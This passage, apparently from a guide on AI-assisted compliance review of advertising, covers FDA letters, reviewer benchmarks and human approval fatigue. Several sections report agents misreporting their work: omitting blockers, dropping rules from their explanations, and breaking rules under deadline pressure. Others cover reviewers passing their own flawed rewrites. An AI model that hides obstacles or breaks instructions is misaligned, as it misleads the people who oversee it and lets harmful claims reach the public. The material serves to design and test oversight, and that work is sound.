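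Specific questions may work better than a general score. The researchers later replaced the rulebook score with ten yes-or-no checks, based on mistakes that human assessors had found in the agent's answers, such as leaving out when the bank would pay a bonus. The share of flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The researchers also added a penalty for ignoring the customer's need at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement.

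The rules belong in the content agent's instructions, but the reviewer still has to test the draft against them, because agents can break rules they have been given. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants. The instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases, and suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. None of the models always complied. When the instructions described the regulation without phrasing it as a command and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, an employee's plea about a deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in every model. After the researchers added an order to follow all laws whatever the user asked, only one model returned to full compliance. Purchasing is very different from writing advertisements, but marketing departments also work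 to deadlines.

### Reading the whole piece

The reviewer needs to see the piece as the public will see it. The Lucemyra homepage prominently displayed BioCorRx's benefit claims, including "Demonstrated safety profile in studies", but visitors had to click on a header to see the risks. The FDA found that this layout misleadingly minimised the risks. A reviewer agent checking the page's extracted text sentence by sentence would probably have marked the risk information as present and missed the problem. The FDA has since told BioCorRx that the company appears to have addressed the violations.

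Some promotions have no written draft. RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* describes a television appearance in which the gymnast Simone Biles, a spokesperson for the drug company Arcutis, discussed the benefits of its drug Zoryve without mentioning the risks. An approval gate limited to scripts and web pages would not have covered her appearance. The company would have had to approve her talking points and brief her on the risks beforehand.

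The most contested recent case is a video for the diabetes drug Ozempic, which the FDA wrote to Novo Nordisk about in February 2026. One actor, in a bright orange shirt, plays Ozempic, and another, in dull gray, plays the other drugs in its class, known as GLP-1s. A third man announces that Ozempic has "the most FDA-approved uses" of any GLP-1 for adults with type 2 diabetes. The man in gray responds with a bird call when he hears that he doesn't have as many.

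The FDA did not dispute the count. It objected that the claim implies everyone with type 2 diabetes could benefit from all the approved uses, when two apply only to patients who also have heart disease or chronic kidney disease. It also argued that the joke and the shirts present Ozempic as superior, although the trials behind those two uses compared the drug with a placebo, not with other GLP-1s. Finally, nothing told viewers that risk information would follow what looked like the end of the advertisement.

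A reviewer who went sentence by sentence and counted approved uses would have passed the main claim. If the reviewer had also listed implied claims, they might have written down "Ozempic works better than its rivals", looked for a trial comparing the drugs and found none. Only someone watching the video could have noticed the shirts or the false ending.

AGG advises review committees to consider what a reader or viewer would take from the most prominent claims before reaching any qualifying language. A reviewer can do this by looking at only the headline, the main picture and the opening lines, writing down what they would lead a customer to believe, and checking each belief against the evidence. It helps if the reviewer has not yet seen the evidence file, because someone who knows about the fund's two bad years may read them into an advertisement that barely mentions them. For the same reason,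 a firm could run its reviewer agent twice, first with only the finished page and a description of the audience, and then with the records.

Some lawyers think the FDA now reads too much into promotions. *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026), by Sidley, a law firm that advises drug companies, compares the Ozempic letter with a 2005 FDA letter about the allergy drug Zyrtec. The Zyrtec advertisement stated that "No other antihistamine is approved to treat more allergies". The FDA accepted that comparison as truthful and not misleading, which is hard to reconcile with its objection to counting Ozempic's uses. Sidley also argues that the First Amendment protects truthful commercial speech, and that the agency needs evidence before it treats a joke and a shirt as claims of superiority.

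The evidence is thin. Sidley discusses FDA experiments with advertisements for a made-up drug, in which people thought the drug worked better when the advertisement compared approved uses than when it compared doses. The researchers called only for further study. The effect was not significant for print, but it was for video, the format of Ozempic's advertisement. The Zyrtec precedent also has limits, because in the same 2005 letter the FDA objected to other parts of that advertisement for implying superiority. Sidley's case is therefore strong on the bare count of approved uses but weaker on the rest of the Ozempic video.

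Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, dismiss the Beyfortus and TOBI Podhaler letters as "filler". They point out that both promotions contained further context, and that nobody is likely to prescribe or use a drug because of such material alone. That seems fair for the Beyfortus emails to doctors, who can be expected to know what the injection does. It seems less fair for the TOBI video, which was for patients, who might well copy what they see.

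An untitled letter sets out the agency's view and is not a court ruling, so a firm may reasonably disagree with one. But the FDA had sent 21 by late July, compared with five letters on drug promotion in all of 2024, and a firm can often satisfy a strict reading with a small change. Sanofi would have had to add three words, though Novo Nordisk would have had to remake a film, which justifies a lawyer's time. A reviewer agent can help by listing claims that contradict a record separately from those that might imply something unsupported. The gate can then reject the first group automatically and escalate the second to a qualified person, who should record the reasons for accepting or rejecting each claim.

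### What the content agent leaves out

A content agent often delivers a draft with a note on how it checked the facts, but the note may omit something important. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models, released in November 2026, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions but did not eliminate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

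At the fund company, this could happen if the payment history fails to open and the content agent takes "6% every year" from an old brochure instead, then delivers the draft with the comment "performance figures checked". The draft looks normal, but the reviewer can discover the problem by opening the payment history or checking the software's log of which files the agent opened.

Agents can also stop consulting records that they are able to read. In early training runs, Stoianov and colleagues found that their support agent had almost stopped searching the bank's documents and was answering from memorised patterns. They counted its searches and judged its claims against what it had retrieved in that conversation. Their software also logs any missing customer record, so nobody depends on the agent to mention it. A content agent needs the same kind of log, and the gate should hold any draft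 for which a required file did not open.

An agent's explanation can also leave out the rule it broke. Okamoto and colleagues classified the explanations in 6,743 trials in which their purchasing assistants had chosen a supplier without the certificate. In 4.0% of them, the agent never mentioned the regulation and justified its choice only by price, quality or delivery time. The share ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% depending on the model. It was higher, at 7% to 27%, in the baseline tests, where no manager or employee pressed the agent to save money or hurry. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the four most compliant models but had the highest shares of violations explained without mentioning the regulation.

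In the other 96% of violations, the agent mentioned the regulation but still recommended an uncertified supplier. A reviewer who searched the explanations for the regulation's name would have found it in nearly all of these cases and might have concluded that the agent had complied.

The evidence file should contain the source, such as the relevant page of the prospectus, rather than the content agent's statement that it checked the claim. The reviewer agent should fetch that page itself and reach its verdict before it sees the content agent's explanation, because a fluent reason for an exception could persuade a language model as easily as a tired person. The explanation is still worth reading afterwards, since the reviewer can start with any missing file or doubtful figure it reports.

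## Choosing and testing an AI compliance reviewer

A reviewer agent is usually a general-purpose language model combined with ordinary software. The model returns a verdict or a score, and its output should also identify any rule broken and quote the words that break it. Two agents built on the same model can perform very differently, depending on which documents the software supplies and how it uses the model's output.

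### What the reviewer receives

Giving an AI reviewer the text of the rules makes a big difference, because language models don't reliably recall laws. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian health policy, includes a question about a medical practice that wants to quote genuine patient reviews on its website. Australian law bans testimonials in advertisements for regulated health services. Only 12 of 28 models answered correctly from memory, but all 28 did when given the clause. A correct answer had to include the maximum fine, so some of the 16 models that failed may have got only the amount wrong. Similarly, in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), a model rated a promotion for an unapproved cancer drug as safe, then changed its verdict once the prompt contained rules on experimental drugs and anecdotal evidence.

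A firm should check which rules its agent sees with each draft. The software in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, the Canadian design with the 0.80 cut-off, stores thirteen legal documents as 847 short passages. When the agent starts up, it retrieves the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and summarises them. It then uses the same summary for every text instead of searching for the rules that apply to each one, so it could easily score a privacy notice without seeing any privacy rules.

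The reviewer also has to take into account whether evidence has been verified. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that some reviewer models accepted statements marked as unverified, while the frontier model they tested did not.

### Scores, panels and agents that escalate

The Canadian agent has the simplest design, a single score with a cut-off. Its developers tested it on fifteen short statements by invented governments, which a language model wrote and the developers labelled. Five complied with the law and ten did not, including one that threatened cyberattacks unless another country signed a trade agreement.

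The agent classified all fifteen texts correctly, but the test was easy, and the developers acknowledge that it included no borderline cases. Every non-compliant text scored 0.05 or less and every compliant one scored at least 0.90. Any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.85 would have worked equally well, so the test provides no evidence for choosing 0.80. The developers also calculate that ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

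A panel divides the review among several specialised agents. *BeautyGuard* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel built with staff at a multinational beauty company. One agent interprets the law, another works through checklists, a third looks for precedents and a fourth suggests ways to reduce the risk. If two agents cite incompatible requirements, the system flags the point for rechecking. The panel reviews proposals for products such as virtual make-up apps, so it can help change the products before anyone builds them.

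Six of the company's experts, two from legal and four from IT, judged the panel. They gave it 77.5 out of 100 for usability, compared with an industry average of 68, and said it took little mental effort to use. But nobody measured how many compliance problems the panel found or missed. The same six experts had helped define what the system should do, so they may have been inclined to rate it favorably. Several of them wanted it to supply information and leave the decision to people, which seems wise given that its accuracy is unknown.

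The third design gives the agent an explicit option to escalate. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an agent that handles compliance questions using 16 principles drawn from the UK FCA's handbook. It can search the rules, cite a provision, answer the question or hand it to a person. Code outside the model enforces fixed rules. For example, it blocks any answer that cites no provision and escalates the question instead.

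Sarkar first tested the fixed rules on 12 tasks, using a simple word-matching program in place of a language model. The program alone escalated none of the tasks that needed a person. With the fixed rules, it escalated two-thirds of them, and the rate of unsafe actions fell from 33% to 8%. Sarkar then ran a small language model twice on 8 tasks, with nominally identical settings. It escalated every task that needed a person in one run, but only half of them in the other. Since roughly a quarter of the tasks needed escalation, the difference may have been a single task. Sarkar treats this variation between runs as the main finding. If a firm tries a new prompt on eight examples and sees an improvement, the same kind of variation may explain it. Sarkar also generated the tasks and the correct answers from templates, without a compliance professional.

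### Lenient and strict mistakes

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better measurement, though for a different kind of document. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. They steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards breaking a particular article of the EU AI Act. Three legal experts, from a team of six law students, graduates and lawyers, rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models, given the relevant article, then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each rating with the experts' median.

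Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest overall, rating all but 7 excerpts within one point of the median. OpenAI's o3-mini was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and stricter on 1.7%. Here are the results for six of the ten models, as percentages of the 120 excerpts.

| Model | Same as the experts | More lenient | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
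| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| o3 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| o3-mini | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 |

Lenient mistakes matter most at an approval gate because they move a draft towards publication, perhaps without further review. Overall agreement is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on the study's main measure of agreement (0.775 and 0.772, where 1 is perfect), and GPT-4o matched the experts exactly more often. But GPT-4o was lenient more than twice as often, so Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have been the safer reviewer.

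A lenient rating lets a bad draft through only when it lifts the draft over the gate's cut-off. If a gate passes drafts rated 4 or 5, a draft that deserves a 1 is still blocked when the reviewer gives it a 2, but one that deserves a 3 passes if the reviewer gives it a 4. A firm should count the mistakes that cross its own cut-off.

If an AI reviewer is too lenient, raising the score needed to pass is probably a better remedy than telling the model to be tougher, because it doesn't change how the model ranks content. When Marino and colleagues changed "rigorous but fair" to "harsh but fair" in GPT-4o's instructions, its average leniency fell from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its average error grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points and it became worse at ranking the excerpts from least to most compliant. Removing the text of the law led to an even larger average error, 0.72 points, and made the model more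 lenient.

The experts agreed only moderately. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5, and two of the six raters had strong tendencies in opposite directions. The median smooths this out, but on some excerpts a model's rating may have been reasonable even though it differed from the median. All ten models have been superseded, so their scores are no guide to what a firm can buy today, though there is no reason to assume that newer models all err in the safe direction.

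### Tests closer to advertising

The most relevant test comes from Purpura and colleagues at Capital One, whose reviewer checks bank marketing against one requirement at a time. They tested it on synthetic drafts, half of which contained a violation. The best version, a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, detected 74% of the violations. Its overall accuracy was 66.5%, which implies it also flagged about 41% of the compliant drafts. These error rates would make it unusable as an automatic gate, but the researchers tested only very small models in this role, and a large one would probably do better.

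In that test, the software recorded "no violation" when it couldn't read the model's reply, and about 5% of the best version's replies were in the wrong format. The Canadian agent's developers counted unreadable replies as flagged, as a gate should. The test also relied on a language model to insert each violation into the drafts and then confirm that it was there, so it left out any violation too subtle for that model to recognise.

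Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, tested models on 1,020 exchanges between users and chatbots about Chinese finance, labelled by three financial experts. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, up to a maximum of 100. On the chatbots' replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 64, while the researchers' own model, also called FinGuard, scored 85 despite being far smaller. The researchers trained it on about half a million examples they generated from 3,120 regulatory documents.

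This suggests that a firm could do well with a small model trained on its own field. But FinGuard had an advantage, since its training examples came from the same process as the test. The violations also included offences such as money laundering and misuse of credit records, which have little in common with an overstated fund advertisement. Marketing a model as "legal" doesn't guarantee that it will review well. Marino and colleagues tried two models trained on legal text, and both agreed with the experts less than o3-mini did. FinGuard was trained on labelled violations instead, which may explain the difference.

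The cut-off mattered even more than the choice of general-purpose model. In Dou and colleagues' comparison, the safety filter Qwen3Guard was run on the same replies with its strict and loose settings for controversial content, and scored 73 and 19 respectively. A buyer who compared two products at their default settings could easily pick the worse one.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) covers a subject closer to advertising, but its dataset contains only text, without the visual signals that often reveal sponsorship. There appears to be no public test of how often the frontier models of late 2026 catch non-compliant claims in real financial promotions or drug advertisements. A firm that sees an accuracy figure in a vendor's brochure should ask which drafts the tool was tested on and who decided the correct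 answers.

### Recognising that a case needs a person

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested whether models can identify requests that need a higher authority. It took 600 situations from public records, such as aviation accident reports and emergency management case studies, and wrote a request for each in four tones: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and suggesting that everyone else had agreed. The model had to cooperate, refuse or escalate, and each option was the right one in about a third of cases.

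Eight models, all now superseded, chose correctly in 59% of cases on average when working alone. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose correctly in 73%. The models escalated in only 3.8% of the cases where they should have cooperated or refused.

In the next test, three specialist agents checked separately for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and a final agent combined their advice. Average accuracy fell to 55% and needless escalation rose to 28%. A single specialist that considered all three questions reached 60% accuracy, with 16% needless escalation. About half of the increase in needless escalation therefore came from asking the extra questions, and the rest from dividing them among separate agents.

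Part of the reason is that some final agents gave a lone warning a lot of weight. Mistral's model followed a lone specialist 70% of the time when that specialist recommended escalating, but only 0.2% of the time when it recommended cooperating. This is partly good for an approval gate, because a person probably should look at an advertisement if one of three specialists finds a problem with it. But needless escalations take time from the people who decide the hard cases. All three specialists were looking for reasons not to proceed, so a panel with different roles might behave differently.

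A very low number of needless escalations can be a bad sign, because an agent that never escalates anything would get a perfect score on this measure. Two of the smallest models, working alone, never escalated needlessly but also had the lowest accuracy, at 41% and 44%. A firm also has to count missed escalations, which are the more dangerous mistake at a gate.

The tone of a request also affected the decisions. Models working alone gave the same decision in all four tones for 84% of the situations, and panels did so for 73%. A gate can avoid most of this problem by hiding the marketing team's messages from the reviewer agent, such as a reminder that the campaign starts at noon.

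On this evidence, a firm should start with a single reviewer agent that checks the draft rule by rule and can escalate. The firm should add specialist agents only if its own tests show that they catch violations the single agent misses. A panel costs more to run, and neither BeautyGuard nor *DiscernBench* gives a reason to expect better decisions from it.

### Shared errors

If the content agent and the reviewer agent use the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a fund can call capital "protected" when it spreads its investments widely. The content agent writes the claim and the reviewer agent approves it because of the same misunderstanding. Giving the reviewer the FCA's guidance on the word might correct this, but giving it a different name and a sterner prompt won't.

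Automatic rewriting can make this worse. When a text fails, the Canadian agent's model rewrites it up to three times, scores each version, and stops as soon as one scores above 0.80. A rewrite can pass with the violation still in it if the new wording means the model no longer detects it. The developers haven't yet tested whether the rewrites are any good.

A model may also favour its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks were research and analysis rather than compliance review, but the finding is a reason for caution if a reviewer agent has to choose between the content agent's wording and a compliance officer's correction.

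Using a reviewer model from another developer should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 16 models that failed the Australian testimonials question are a small example of a shared gap.

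Conversely, two models from one developer can err in opposite directions. In Marino and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 was stricter than the experts on 41% of excerpts, and o3-mini on only 2%. Extra training can also make related models err differently. Dou and colleagues built FinGuard from one of three Qwen models, and they show it catching two violations that all three passed. They chose those examples to illustrate FinGuard's strengths, so the examples don't show how often this happens. To check this for its own drafts, a firm can run both models on the same test cases and count the violations that both miss.

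Fixed rules in code fail differently from any language model. A short program can check that a draft with a performance figure also contains the required warning, that each percentage matches the payment history, and that every cited rule exists. Code gives the same answer every time, and a compliance officer can read the rule to see why it flagged a draft. But it only catches problems its author anticipated, whereas a second model might well flag a reworded claim such as "dependable income, year after year".

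Sarkar's test shows how narrow a fixed rule can be. The software blocked answers without a citation, but in both runs the language model cited something in every answer it gave, so the rule never blocked anything. The score for whether the cited provisions existed in the rulebook was only 0.50 in one run and 0.38 in the other. The rule should have looked up each citation in the rulebook.

Fixed rules are cheap, so a firm should start by writing them for every requirement it can state exactly. The rules should run on every draft, including those a model has passed. A second model is worth paying for when the remaining violations depend on meaning, such as an implied promise, and tests show that it catches some the first model misses. If the budget covers only one, fixed rules are the safer choice for routine advertisements with standard warnings. A second model probably adds more for drug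 promotions, where many of the problems come from what a patient would infer.

### A test plan for the firm's own reviewer

Since no public test settles the matter, the firm has to run its own test before the agent decides anything. The best material to start with is the firm's own past drafts, including those that reviewers rejected, customers complained about or a regulator objected to. An old approval doesn't prove that a draft was compliant, so qualified people should label the approved drafts again. Well-known public cases are less useful. A model may have been trained on the FDA's letter about the Ozempic video, in which case recognising that advertisement shows little about how it would judge a new one.

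Two people should label each draft separately, without seeing the agent's verdict. Dou and colleagues' experts initially agreed on about 87% of labels, changed 108 after discussion and discarded 30 exchanges they couldn't resolve. A firm should keep such cases and label them "escalate", because the reviewer agent shouldn't decide alone on a draft that the firm's own experts can't agree on.

Past cases alone are usually too easy, so the test also needs near-misses. Purpura and colleagues made theirs by changing a compliant draft as little as possible to break one requirement, and then changing it back. Dou and colleagues paired "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements". These pairs show whether the reviewer's decisions depend on what a claim means or only on certain words. A person should write or check each change so that the test doesn't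 leave out problems a language model can't detect.

For the fund from the earlier examples, some of the test cases might look like this.

| Draft | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "The fund has paid 6% every year" | Reject | Whether the agent reads the payment history |
| Payments for all five years, with the warnings beside them | Pass | False alarms on a sound draft |
| Only the three good years, with the same warnings | Reject | One-sided selection of true figures |
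| "Dependable income, year after year" | Reject | The same message without a number |
| Targeted returns, with no audience stated | Escalate | Whether the agent notices missing information |
| The sound draft, with "6%" in huge type over a photograph of a yacht | Escalate | The overall impression of the finished page |

The firm should also include two drafts that shouldn't pass, one whose payment history won't open and one whose only support is a statement marked as unverified.

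A firm needs many test cases to confirm a high detection rate. If a reviewer's true detection rate is *d*, the chance that it catches *n* violations in a row is *dⁿ*. A reviewer with a rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a firm that wants to be reasonably sure of a rate above 95% needs to test about 59 non-compliant drafts with no misses. For 99%, it needs about 300. It needs that many for each type of violation it wants to be sure about, because a reviewer that catches missing warnings may still miss an implied promise.

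The results should include the detection rate and the false alarm rate, with escalations counted separately. An agent that escalates every draft stops every violation but does no useful work. The two rates also help the firm choose its cut-off. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts are non-compliant, a wrong rejection does harm *R*, and a wrong approval does 20 times as much. At a cut-off of 0.80, the agent catches 90% of the non-compliant drafts and stops 10% of the compliant ones. At 0.90, it catches 96% but stops 25%.

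If the gate simply rejects every draft it stops, the lower cut-off is slightly better. It causes 290*R* of harm per 1,000 drafts, from 10 wrong approvals and 90 wrong rejections, compared with 305*R* for the higher one. If a person instead reviews every stopped draft and decides correctly, and each review adds 0.2*R*, the total is 236*R* for the lower cut-off and 144*R* for the higher one. The higher cut-off is then clearly better, so a strict AI reviewer is much more practical when a person checks the drafts it stops. These figures are invented, but a firm can use its own. It should choose the cut-off on one part of its test cases and measure the error rates on the rest, or the results will look better than they are.

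The firm should also run each case several times. The Canadian developers scored one compliant text five times and got 0.95, 0.95, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.90, the same text would have passed three times and failed twice. Failing a compliant draft is only a nuisance, but if the reviewer sometimes passes a non-compliant draft, a content agent that keeps resubmitting it will eventually get it through. The test should count a non-compliant draft as a miss if it passes even once.

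A firm should fully retest its AI reviewer whenever the underlying model changes. During the development of the Canadian agent, the provider withdrew the model it was using, and the developers switched to another by changing one setting and leaving the prompts as they were. The new model may approve content the old one would have rejected, and a cut-off chosen for one may not suit the other. If the provider allows it, the firm should keep the old model running until the new one has passed. It should also ask for notice of updates, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

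A rule change, such as the SEC's October decision on targeted returns, requires new labels and a new test. A reviewer can do badly on unfamiliar rules. Dou and colleagues tested FinGuard on 100 violations based on policy documents from outside its training material, and its F1 score of 68 works out to 52 violations caught. After further training on those documents, it caught 88. The test contained no compliant examples, so false alarms may also have increased. Measuring them would require a test with both compliant and non-compliant drafts.

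When comparing the old and new versions of the reviewer, the firm should read every test draft whose verdict changed, because the total number of errors can stay the same even if the new version catches five missing warnings that the old one missed and passes five false promises that the old one caught.

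## Making human approval a real check

Some violations will get past even a well-tested reviewer agent, and most firms count on the human approver to catch them. Experiments on doctors, programmers and volunteers suggest that approvers will often miss them. People tend to follow a machine's verdict, they overlook problems they rarely see, and their attention fades as they approve more items. None of these experiments tested compliance officers, so how well the findings apply depends largely on how closely each task resembles an approver's job.

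### Following the machine's verdict

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated aids and described two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A reviewer agent might miss the implied promise in "dependable income, year after year", and the approver, seeing no flag, might miss it too. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by deleting a required warning that the agent called redundant. Omissions are the bigger worry at an approval gate because the agent has already passed most drafts that reach the approver.

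Experts and novices both made these mistakes, as did individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. People also monitored automation less carefully when they had other tasks to attend to, as a principal who reads drafts between meetings does. The review predates language models, though, which can give a fluent reason for a wrong verdict.

People are also less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they already thought well of AI. Annotation is simpler than compliance review, but the effect of effort probably carries over. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a long form, reviewers will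 approve some bad drafts.

An experiment in pathology comes closer to an approver's job, since experts had to decide which side of a threshold each case fell on. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes how medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the 560, so when its advice was wrong, it probably misled the experts more than 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

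Professionals doing their own work may resist automation bias better than most experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. A principal who could lose a registration has more reason to check than an online worker paid by the task.

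### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers searched artificial images of baggage. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the scans in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven weren't too faint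 to see. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists should have had more reason to concentrate in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver might see a missing warning every week, but an outdated claim to be "the only" drug of its kind only once in a thousand drafts.

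The problem seems to be judgement more than eyesight. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them apart from other items about as well as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. It averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but the true figure is probably lower because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts.

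This is a problem for approval gates because a good reviewer agent makes violations rare. In the earlier invented example with the 0.80 cut-off, the agent passes 820 of every 1,000 drafts, and 10 of these, or 1.2%, are non-compliant. Violations are about as rare for the approver as cancers were for the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study. If the firm improves the agent, violations become even rarer, and the approver becomes more likely to miss those that remain.

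Reading an advertisement differs from searching a picture, however, because an approver has to decide which claims count as misleading. Caruso and colleagues cite classification experiments in which people who got no feedback widened a category as its members became rarer, so they flagged more borderline cases. The rare-target effect was also stronger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and approvers seldom learn that. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* points to studies in which medical experts missed more targets when targets were rare, even without feedback, probably because they knew how rare the targets were. Approvers also know that most drafts are fine, so they probably suffer from the effect to some degree, but nobody can estimate its size from these experiments.

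### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among programmers who use the company's coding agent. The agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

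In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

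The testers also added very little to the automated check. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed (about 5%), which were the ones that needed a second opinion. The check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. An approver in a regulated firm reads fewer, finished pieces and is accountable for each one. I expect them to catch far more than 13.6%, but the decline over a long session is harder to dismiss.

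Users were much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and rejected 39% of them. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but plans appear less often than commands and give people something substantial to think about. For an approval gate, this favours one careful decision on the finished piece over a separate click for every sentence.

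Frequent requests also lead people to bypass them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An overloaded principal might similarly approve a batch of emails after reading only the subject lines.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most approval gates.

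The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

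The pattern has held for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on small samples. One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which found that people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

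These averages come from experiments in which people could overrule the AI in either direction, but a gate doesn't have to allow that. If the approver can block drafts that the agent passed but can't release drafts that it rejected, even a poor approver can't lower the detection rate. At worst, they will block more good drafts. If a firm wants to allow the agent's rejections to be overturned, it should give that job to a better-qualified person.

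The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The finding is only a correlation, but this division of work suits approval gates. The reviewer agent could check percentages, citations and required warnings, while the approver judges the overall impression instead of repeating those checks.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. The requirement then legitimises a faulty system without correcting it, because officials feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have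 rejected. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the overseer.

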